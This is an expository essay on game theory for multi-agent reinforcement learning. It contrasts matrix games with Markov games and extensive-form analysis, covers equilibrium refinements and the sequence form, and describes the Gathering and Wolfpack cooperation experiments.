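# The limits of matrix games for analysing agents that act over time and learn

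## Matrix games, Markov games and learning agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other parties decide. Its simplest model is the matrix game, or normal-form game, a table that lists a few actions for each player and gives every player a payoff for each combination. Social scientists and biologists have used these tables for decades to study when self-interested parties cooperate. AI researchers also use them to work out what AI systems have an incentive to do when several share an environment.

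Unlike the players in a matrix game, an agent that learns by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) may act over thousands of steps, and its behaviour changes as it learns. Such agents are usually modelled with a Markov game, or stochastic game, in which the players' joint actions determine both their rewards and the situation they face next. A matrix game is a very small Markov game. How much of what it shows about incentives still holds in a larger one depends on what each model assumes.

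### The table and its equilibria

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described a game in which each player has a finite set of strategies and each combination of strategies, one per player, determines every player's payoff. A two-player game of this kind can be written as a table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column without seeing that choice, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

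Three such tables come up often. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives them the following payoffs, where C means "cooperate" and D means "defect".

Prisoner's Dilemma

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag Hunt

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken

| | C | D |
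|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| D | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both.

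Because the tables are symmetric, four letters describe each of them. R (reward) is what each player earns from mutual cooperation and P (punishment) what each earns from mutual defection. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns S (sucker) and the defector T (temptation). Leibo and colleagues count a table as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

- $R > P$: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
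- $R > S$: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting the other player or falling victim to it.
- $T > R$, which they call greed, or $P > S$, which they call fear, or both.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as $T - R$ and fear as $P - S$, so the terms describe payoffs rather than emotions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both equal 1. In the Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. In Chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −1, so that certainty gives the player a reason to defect.

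Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A player's expected payoff is then the average of their payoffs in the cells, weighted by each cell's probability. Suppose the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time and the column player a quarter of the time. The four cells CC, CD, DC and DD then have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8. The row player averages 1.25 and the column player 2.25.

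A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one equilibrium, mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 1 point by defecting. Researchers call this kind of potential gain exploitability. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both players cooperate and get 4 each, both defect and get 1 each, or both toss a fair coin and average 2 each. Chicken also has three. In two, one player cooperates and the other defects, and in the third both toss a fair coin and average 2 each.

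Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of best replies to it and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination must be among its own best replies. Some games have no equilibrium without randomising. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whichever faces they show, the loser would win by switching.

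Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same amount. A general-sum game, such as any of the three tables, has neither restriction. Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. In the Stag Hunt, each player earns 4, 2 or 1 depending on the equilibrium, so predicting that the players will reach an equilibrium does not determine what they will earn.

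### Correlated play and regret

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. Robert Aumann relaxed that requirement in 1974. In his version, a mediator draws a joint action at random from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard its recommendation, gains by disobeying.

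Suppose the mediator in Chicken draws CC, CD or DC with probability 1/3 each. A player who hears D knows that the other has heard C, and earns 4 by obeying or 3 by disobeying. A player who hears C thinks the other is equally likely to play C or D, and expects 2 either way. Neither player has a reason to disobey, and their combined payoff averages 5.33, compared with at most 5 in any Nash equilibrium of the game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same point with a different Chicken table and adds that, for software agents, the mediator can be a random seed that all of them read before they act.

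Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It requires only that obeying the mediator does at least as well as committing to one fixed strategy before hearing anything. The two conditions allow the same distributions when two players have two actions each, but not in rock-paper-scissors. If the mediator draws one of the three ties, each with probability 1/3, a player who commits in advance to rock wins, loses and draws equally often. This is no better than obeying, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win by switching to paper.

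Coarse correlated equilibrium has a close tie to regret, a quantity that a player can compute from its own record of play. Regret is what the player lost by not using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over $N$ rounds,

$$\text{Reg}_i(N) = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left[ u_i(a', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right],$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a^t$ is what everyone did in round $t$, and $a_{-i}^t$ is what everyone except $i$ did. If every player's regret per round shrinks to zero, then, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the frequencies with which joint actions occur approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

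The formula holds the other players' moves fixed, which can give odd results. Two players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds earn 30 each. Constant defection against ten cooperative moves would have earned 40, so each player has a regret of 10, even though an attentive partner would have been unlikely to keep cooperating after the first defection.

### Games that last

In a repeated game, players play the same matrix game, called the stage game, in every round. They can see what happened in earlier rounds, so their strategies can depend on it. For example, the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

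Theorists compare streams of payoffs using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplying a payoff $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$. If both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma follow grim trigger, each earns 3 per round, worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player who defects earns 4 once and then 1 per round, worth $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is worth at least as much whenever $\gamma \geq 1/3$. So mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game even for players who are only modestly patient.

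The folk theorem generalises this. Roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from being told that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. That seems right, so the interesting question about any pair of agents is which equilibrium they reached and why.

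In a repeated game, players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, but the payoff table never changes. In a Markov game, the payoffs can change with the state of the game. Lloyd Shapley introduced this model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step, every player observes the current state $s$, or in some versions only part of it, and all players act at the same time. The state and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ together determine a reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each player $i$ and the probability of every possible next state.

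What a player brings to such a game is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the player might observe. A language model that works as an agent fits the definition as well: it observes the text in its context window, and its action is the text that it writes next. The long-run value to player $i$ of starting in state $s_0$, when the players follow the joint policy $\pi$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

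$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(s_0, \mathbf{a}_0) + \gamma\, r_i(s_1, \mathbf{a}_1) + \gamma^2\, r_i(s_2, \mathbf{a}_2) + \cdots \big].$$

The expectation averages over randomness in the players' choices and in the transitions. Leibo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In this formula, $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the players, so the value of one player's policy depends on the policies the others follow. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a two-state zero-sum game in which one pair of policies is worth 6.71 to the row player. The most that the row player can guarantee itself against a competent opponent is 4.74, and the difference comes entirely from the opponent's mistakes in that pair.

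A small example shows what states can do to a dilemma. Two crews fish the same water. While the stock is healthy, each season pays them according to the Prisoner's Dilemma table, with C for holding back and D for fishing hard. If either crew fishes hard, the stock collapses, and neither earns anything from the next season on. Take $\gamma = 0.9$. Two crews that always hold back earn $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ each. A crew that fishes hard against a restrained one earns 4 and then nothing, the restrained crew earns 0, and two crews that both fish hard earn 1 each. With whole policies as rows and columns, the payoffs become:

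| | Always hold back | Always fish hard |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 30, 30 | 0, 4 |
| Always fish hard | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt. There is no greed, because 4 is less than 30, and only fear remains. Restraint by both crews is an equilibrium over the long run, even though a single season looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would be expected to overfish. The result also depends on patience. If $\gamma$ is below 1/4, mutual restraint is worth less than 4 and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

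A matrix game is the smallest case of a Markov game, with a single state and a single step. The sum in the value formula then has one term, $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, which is the entry in the table. With only one state, a policy is one set of probabilities over actions, which is a mixed strategy. If play continues in that single state, the result is a repeated game. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot carry out grim trigger here, because the state does not record who defected, so the agent needs some memory.

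### Learning a policy

A textbook player uses the payoff table to pick a strategy, but a reinforcement learner typically has no table and learns by playing. It starts with some policy, often close to random, and shifts it towards whatever earned more reward. Some algorithms estimate how much each action is worth in each situation and favour the best, while others adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Neither kind needs a description of the rules or of the other players' payoffs.

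If the other players never change, learning works as it does for a single agent, because the others are just part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal policy in that environment is exactly a best response to them. In the Stag Hunt, a learner whose partner always cooperates finds that C yields 4 and D yields 3, so it learns to cooperate. If its partner always defects, C yields 0 and D yields 1, so it learns to defect.

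When both agents are learning, what one learned while its partner cooperated misleads it once the partner starts to defect, and its own changes mislead the partner in the same way. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call this non-stationarity, because each agent experiences the others' improvement as a change in its environment. It undermines the usual guarantees that learning will settle on a best policy.

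Garrido-Merchán distinguishes equilibrium from the behaviour of learning agents. An equilibrium is a consistency condition that identifies the combinations of strategies from which no player wants to deviate. It does not establish whether the players will reach such a combination. Learning agents follow a path through possible policies, and two learning rules can produce different paths in the same game.

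### What the table assumes

Anyone who models such agents with a matrix game makes five assumptions.

- Each player has only a few choices. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained chose among eight moves at each of 1,000 steps per episode.
- Each choice is atomic, a single indivisible move. Leibo and colleagues object that cooperation is a property of policies and comes in degrees; neither of their two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, has an action called "defect".
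- The players choose at once. Agents that act over time can often see what another agent is starting to do and respond before it has finished.
- The payoffs are known, to the players and to whoever analyses the game. Learning agents have to discover them, usually with only a partial view of the state, and an outside analyst may have to estimate them from simulations.
- The players choose and do not learn. In training, each agent's policy keeps moving, and so does the best response to it.

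In principle, a matrix can represent any finite game that unfolds over time. Each row stands for a complete plan, which specifies what one player will do in every situation it could distinguish, and each column stands for such a plan for the other player. The players choose their plans once, simultaneously, and each cell holds the expected result of playing two plans against each other. Garrido-Merchán states this equivalence and notes that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. The dispute is therefore over how much larger the game becomes when rewritten as a matrix, and what the rewriting hides.

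## Rewriting a sequential game as a matrix

To turn a sequential game into a matrix of complete plans, an analyst first lists the situations each player could face. A plan, or pure strategy, must name an action for every one of them, even those the player never expects to reach. The payoffs in each cell are averages over any chance events.

The fishing game has two states, a healthy stock and a collapsed one. A crew that bases its choices only on the state of the stock has 2 × 2 = 4 plans, but its choice after a collapse affects nobody's payoff. The four plans therefore form two pairs with identical payoffs, so a table with two plans per crew is enough to show every payoff.

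Few sequential games reduce to a small matrix, because a player that faces $k$ situations with $m$ actions in each has $m^k$ plans. With 10 states and 4 actions, each player has $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and a matrix for two such players has about 1.1 trillion cells. With 100 states and 8 actions, each player has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ such policies.

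Memory adds more plans. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of three rounds, a player that remembers everything could face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, which gives it $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 plans. Many of these differ only in useless instructions, since a plan that opens with C needs no instruction for what to do after opening with D. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) defines reduced-normal-form plans, which omit such instructions. Each plan then has seven instructions, which leaves 128 plans. Over ten rounds, however, even the reduced list has $2^{1023}$ plans, a number with 308 digits.

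### Trees, information sets and memory

The extensive form describes the same game as a tree. At each node, a player or chance makes a move, each branch is one possible move, and the payoffs are at the ends of the tree. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. In poker, for example, an information set contains all the nodes with the same cards in the player's hand and the same public history. A tree can also represent simultaneous moves. One player moves first, and the other player's nodes all belong to one information set, so the second player cannot react to the first move.

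Garrido-Merchán uses a coin flip to show how an agent's information sets affect its score. Chance flips the coin, and the agent scores 1 for naming the right side. If the agent cannot see the coin, both of its nodes lie in one information set and it averages 0.5 whatever it does. If it can see the coin, it has two information sets and scores 1 every time.

A player in a game tree can randomise with a mixed strategy, drawing one complete plan before play starts, or with a behavioural strategy, drawing an action at each information set it reaches. A reinforcement learner's policy is a behavioural strategy, whereas players in a matrix game use mixed strategies. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets what it has seen or done. For any mixed strategy, such a player has a behavioural strategy that produces every outcome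 with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and the reverse also holds.

At each information set, the policy that matches a mixture of plans considers only the plans that could lead there. It chooses each action with probability equal to the weight of the plans that choose that action, divided by the total weight of the plans considered. For example, if a player stays out with probability 1/2, enters and goes left with probability 1/3, and enters and goes right with probability 1/6, the matching policy enters with probability 1/2 and, after entering, goes left with probability 2/3.

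This equivalence fails for players who forget their earlier moves. Suppose an agent picks left or right twice and cannot remember its first pick when it makes the second. If it draws a plan at random in advance, it can go left twice half the time and right twice half the time. It cannot do this by randomising separately at each step, because even chances produce mismatched picks half the time. Garrido-Merchán points out that perfect recall depends on the agent's architecture. A network that reads only the current observation lacks it, as does an agent whose context window has dropped the start of the episode. For such agents, an equilibrium of the matrix may require behaviour that none of their individual policies can produce.

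### The sequence form

Kuhn poker is a small game played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. After a bet by either player, the other folds or calls. Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, so each has $2^6$ = 64 plans and the table has 4,096 cells. A behavioural strategy needs only six probabilities, one for each of the player's information sets.

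Those six probabilities are awkward to optimise directly, because expected payoffs contain products of a player's own probabilities, such as the chance of checking times the chance of then calling. The sequence form avoids the problem by treating each product as a single variable. Every sequence of a player's own actions gets a weight $x$, equal to the product of that player's probabilities along the sequence. For a first player holding the jack, the weights satisfy

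$$x(\text{check}) + x(\text{bet}) = 1,$$
$$x(\text{check, fold}) + x(\text{check, call}) = x(\text{check}).$$

A player who bets the jack a quarter of the time and otherwise checks and then folds has weights of 1/4 on betting, 3/4 on checking, 3/4 on checking then folding, and 0 on checking then calling. If $x$ and $y$ list the two players' weights, the first player's expected payoff is $x^{\top} A y$, where $A$ contains the payoff for each pair of sequences that can end a hand, multiplied by the probability of the deal. For fixed $y$, this expected payoff is linear in $x$, and so are the constraints.

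An equilibrium of a zero-sum game can then be found by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Kuhn poker needs 13 variables per player, four for each of the three cards and one for the empty sequence. Garrido-Merchán reports that the game is worth −1/18 of a chip per hand to the first player.

Several researchers arrived at this idea independently, beginning with Romanovskii in 1962. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) developed it for computation, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended it in the same year to two-player games that are not zero-sum. The number of sequences is one more than the total number of actions across a player's information sets, so it grows linearly with the size of the tree. A player with 100 information sets and 8 actions at each has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ plans but only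 801 sequences. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (2002) reports experiments in which only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games.

The number of rows therefore explodes because of the table, not the game. The tree can still be enormous, however. Two agents that each choose among eight moves for 1,000 steps, as in the experiments by Leibo and colleagues, can produce about $10^{1806}$ series of moves. A method whose computation grows linearly with that number is useless. For games this large, researchers work with states, estimate a smaller matrix from policies they have trained, or merge information sets.

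Merging different situations forces a player to treat them alike, which an opponent can exploit. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model propose features for grouping poker hands, then solved the simplified game. In two Texas hold'em endgames, their groupings cut exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping hands by expected strength. This gap shows how much the solution can depend on which situations the analyst merges.

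### What happens to the order of play

Size is a practical problem, and the sequence form solves much of it. A different worry is that two games with different orders of play can have the same table. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, which leaves both firms with −1, or accommodates, which gives both 1. Each firm has two plans:

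| | Fight if entry occurs | Accommodate if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The table has two equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. (The entrant also stays out in equilibrium if the incumbent plans to fight with any probability of at least 1/2.)

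Planning to fight does not reduce the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so it would accommodate. The equilibrium without entry therefore depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out.

Subgame perfection excludes such threats. A subgame consists of a decision node and everything that follows it, provided that the player moving there knows exactly which node has been reached and that no information set lies partly inside the subgame and partly outside it. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame in which fighting is not an equilibrium, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is entry followed by accommodation.

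When no information is hidden, backward induction finds subgame-perfect equilibria. It solves the last decisions first, replaces each with the payoffs it leads to, and works back to the start. Garrido-Merchán identifies this with dynamic programming, which underlies much of reinforcement learning. In games with hidden information, few nodes start a subgame, so theorists use sequential equilibrium instead. It adds beliefs about which node of an information set the player has reached and requires them to be consistent with the strategies.

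The same 2×2 table also describes a game in which both firms decide at once. In that game, an incumbent that chooses to fight commits itself before it knows whether the other firm will enter, and it cannot reconsider later. If the incumbent instead commits first and in public, the entrant can react and has four plans, so the table is different. By backward induction, the incumbent then commits to fighting and earns 2, because the entrant stays out. A matrix thus shows what each player can condition its choice on, but not whether the player can later reconsider that choice.

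### Removing the threat within the table

Defenders of the matrix can reject the empty threat without looking at the tree, because accommodating weakly dominates fighting. This means that accommodating never gives the incumbent a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. If the entrant enters by mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the incumbent's expected payoff is $2\varepsilon$ higher from accommodating than from fighting, so any concern about mistakes is enough to eliminate the threat.

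Game theorists have used this idea to define refinements, which are conditions that select among Nash equilibria. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed keeping only equilibria that are limits of play in which every strategy has at least some small probability. In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium, which also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one plan has a lower expected payoff than another, a player uses it at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as the other, and a proper equilibrium is a limit of such play as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

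*The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that shows what the extra condition achieves. Player 1 hides a coin showing heads or tails and may add a gift of $1. Player 2 sees whether there is a gift, guesses the side, and wins $1 from player 1 if correct. Player 1 should never give the gift, and without one, both players should choose heads or tails with equal probability. If a gift appears anyway, some refinements allow player 2 to guess heads every time, on the assumption that a player who gives a gift by mistake tends to have chosen heads.

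Proper equilibrium does not allow this. If player 2 always guesses heads after a gift, then a gift with heads costs player 1 $2 and a gift with tails costs $1. The tails mistake is cheaper and therefore much more common, so player 2 should guess tails. The same reasoning rules out always guessing tails, and the only remaining option is to guess heads and tails with equal probability.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) built on such results in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, proposing three conditions for a self-enforcing solution: backward induction, the elimination of dominated strategies, and invariance. Invariance means that games with the same reduced normal form (the table without redundant rows and columns) have the same solutions. They defined a solution as a set of equilibria, rather than a single one, in a way that satisfies all three conditions, and proved that every game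 has at least one solution. In their view, the normal form "captures all the relevant information for decision purposes".

A 1984 theorem by Eric van Damme supports analysing a game tree through its table, or normal form. Every proper equilibrium of the table corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree, in which players choose well at every information set while allowing for small mistakes by others. Since proper equilibrium depends only on the table, this holds for every tree that produces that table. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) continues this approach. It defines solutions as sets of Nash equilibria and requires each solution of a tree's normal form to contain a strategy profile equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of that tree.

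### Computing proper equilibria without the table

Proper equilibrium compares complete plans, so finding one seems to require the exponential list again. The classic method sorts all of a player's plans from best to worst and gives the plan in position $i$ a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^i$. Zhang and colleagues proved that computing these probabilities is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems such as packing a bag within a weight limit. In their proof, the position of a certain plan in the sorted list equals the number of ways to pack the bag.

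The probabilities also become extremely small. Suppose a player makes ten yes-or-no choices, where saying yes lowers the player's payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Any plan with a yes to the last choice is worse than all 512 plans with a no to it. Even with $\varepsilon$ set to 1/2, the player can say yes to the last choice with probability at most $2^{-503}$. With 30 choices, writing down the corresponding probability would take more than 500 million binary digits.

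Zhang and colleagues avoid both difficulties by ranking sequences. They score each sequence by the most the player could earn while following it, and allow a worse sequence at most $\varepsilon$ times the weight of a better one. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this yields exactly the proper equilibria of the table. Hou, Cao and Dang independently reached the same equivalence in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026). Finding a proper equilibrium of a two-player tree is therefore PPAD-complete, exactly as hard as finding a single Nash equilibrium. For zero-sum trees, Miltersen and Sørensen found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2008.

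Algorithms for the general case are still slow in practice. Hou and colleagues tested two on 20 random games of each size. The better one always succeeded on the smallest games. On three-player games at most seven moves long, with two actions at each information set, it took about 2,800 times as long and failed in 5% of cases. The other failed on all of these larger games within the limits the researchers set.

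These results support Kohlberg and Mertens by showing that a solution defined on the table can be practical. They also show that the table is limited as a working tool, because the computation relies on knowing which actions follow which, and a list of rows and payoffs does not contain that information.

### Is the reduced normal form enough?

One objection is that the matrix can hide the risk of a mistake later in the game. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the example of a player who can choose Out for a payoff of 1, or choose In and then choose between G, with a payoff of 1, and B, with a payoff of 0. In the matrix, "Out" and "In, then G" both have a payoff of 1, and proper equilibrium permits either. But if the player might choose B by mistake, In is worth slightly less than 1, so the player should choose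 Out.

Ganzfried therefore studies a version of proper equilibrium that compares actions at each information set while holding everything else fixed, including the player's own later mistakes. Only the strategy of playing Out, while planning to play G after In, satisfies it. This version suits agents that explore. An agent that picks one of its two actions at random 10% of the time, and otherwise picks the best, will choose B 5% of the time, so its expected payoff from In is 0.95. An analyst could build such errors into the payoffs, but only by going back to the tree to see where they occur. Ganzfried does not argue that this version is always better, but shows that it too can be computed in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum trees.

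The table and the tree can also give different results when players' reasoning is limited. In level-k models, a level-1 player best-responds to an unsophisticated level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) gives an example in which a level-2 player, choosing a whole plan in advance from the table, expects the opponent to end the game and is indifferent among all its own plans. In the tree, the player can revise that expectation during play. If the opponent does not end the game, the player concludes that the opponent is level-0 and has a reason to prefer some actions to others.

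For agents that learn, the most serious objection comes from Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*. They accept that the normal form contains everything a player needs if its beliefs about the other players are fixed. But learners have to form those beliefs from what they observe, and two games with the same normal form can let them observe different things.

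Their model has large populations of patient, long-lived agents who meet at random, play, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In one game, three players move in turn. Each can pass or drop out, and dropping out ends the game. Backward induction predicts that all three pass. Yet the population can settle into a pattern in which first players drop out because they expect second players to drop out too. Second players rarely get to move, so they have little reason to give up expected payoff to try passing, and they never find out that third players would pass. When the same agents play the normal form and see one another's complete plans after each match, this pattern cannot last, and everyone learns to pass.

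Learning also undermines the elimination of dominated strategies, on which the defence of the table relies. Clark and colleagues consider this game, in which the column player moves only if the row player enters, and cannot see whether it chose In1 or In2:

| | R | L |
|---|---|---|
| In2 | −5, −1 | 2, 1 |
| In1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In1 always gives the row player less than Out, so it is dominated. If In1 were removed, the column player would answer entry with L, and the row player would choose In2 and earn 2. But a newcomer that does not know how column players behave may use In1 as a test, since it loses only 1, while In2 could lose 5. If most entrants are running this test, the column player's best reply is R. Newcomers then learn that they do better by staying out, so In1 sustains this outcome even though it is rarely played.

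Clark and colleagues also propose adding to the normal form a description of what each player observes after each outcome. The enlarged table then leads to the same learned outcomes as the tree. They find that some details of the tree are irrelevant to learning. Merging two consecutive decisions by the same player can change the sequential equilibria but does not change what the population learns. So Kohlberg and Mertens have a good case for players who know the game and reason about it, but a payoff table alone omits what players observe, which affects what they learn.

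Reinforcement learners usually have even less information than the agents in this model, who know their own payoffs. An incumbent trained in a market that nobody enters gets no reward that distinguishes fighting from accommodating. If entry happens in one round out of a thousand, accommodating earns only 0.002 more per round on average, which noise in the rewards could easily hide. The incumbent may keep threatening to fight simply because it started out that way.

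### How hard a row is to find

Adding observations to the matrix still leaves every row equally easy to choose. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions with four possible actions each. One series of actions earns 10 and every other series earns 1. In the matrix, that series is the best row, and a rational player chooses it. An agent that explores at random gets no sign that it is getting closer, and needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to find it.

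Rows also differ in how complicated their policies are. "Always defect" is a single instruction, while grim trigger also needs memory. An arbitrary policy for 100 states and 8 actions takes 300 bits to write down, 3 for each state, and most such policies have no shorter description. A player in a matrix game can adopt any of these policies without having to learn it. If an agent does have to learn its policy, and cooperating takes a more complicated policy than defecting, the agent may end up defecting even where the payoffs favour cooperation.

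## Cooperation and defection as learned behaviour

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues argued that how hard a policy is to learn can affect whether agents cooperate. They also listed five ways in which real social dilemmas differ from matrix games, where cooperation and defection are atomic actions. Real dilemmas unfold over time, and players decide only roughly simultaneously and with partial information. Cooperation comes in degrees, and it is a property of policies rather than of single actions. A wolf that steps towards its prey, for example, could be joining a hunt or racing to get there first.

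### Sequential social dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues proposed a model that has these features but keeps the conflict between individual and collective interests. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies: $\Pi^C$, which count as cooperation, and $\Pi^D$, which count as defection. Suppose each player uses either a policy $\pi^C$ from the first set or a policy $\pi^D$ from the second. For play that starts in state $s$, the value formula for Markov games gives player 1's expected discounted reward in each of the four pairings:

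$$R(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \qquad S(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s),$$
$$T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s), \qquad P(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s).$$

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting states, these values satisfy the four conditions for a matrix social dilemma. The fishing game is one, with "always hold back" as the cooperative policy and "always fish hard" as the defecting policy.

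Researchers still use this definition. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) proves that a resource-sharing game for language-model agents meets it. The 2017 version assumes the two players have the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to players with different payoffs by requiring each player's own payoffs to meet the conditions.

Because cooperation comes in degrees, the analyst has to decide which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. Leibo and colleagues do this with a measure of behaviour, such as a policy's aggressiveness $\alpha(\pi)$, and two thresholds. A policy is cooperative if $\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c$ and defecting if $\alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d$. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, a policy that scores 0.2 is neither.

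The thresholds can determine which dilemma the analyst finds. Suppose two gentle players earn 10 each. A moderately aggressive player earns 9 against a gentle one, who gets 7, and two moderately aggressive players earn 8 each. An analyst who compares the gentle and moderately aggressive policies finds a Stag Hunt. Suppose also that a very aggressive player earns 12 against a gentle one, who gets 3, and two very aggressive players earn 5 each. An analyst who sets a higher threshold for defection, and so compares the gentle and very aggressive policies, finds a Prisoner's Dilemma in the same game. The payoff table therefore depends on the choice of policies as well as on the game.

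### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games to test the idea. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a set time. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. The researchers measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both were in play and counted aggressive policies as defection.

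In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are there, on the reasoning that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. The study measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture and counted hunting alone as defection.

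Each agent could see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Its eight moves were a step in one of four directions, a turn to the left or right, firing the beam, and standing still. It learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect from making move $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best moves afterwards. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, the agent corrects its estimate:

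$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the correction. Early in training the agents moved entirely at random. The share of random moves then fell steadily to 10%. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps. The two agents learned independently, so each faced a non-stationary environment.

In Gathering, agents became highly aggressive when slow regrowth made apples scarce or when a hit agent stayed out for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. In Wolfpack, a larger capture radius or team bonus led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate, both of which a matrix would list as "cooperate". They could meet first and then hunt together, or one could find the prey and wait for the other to arrive.

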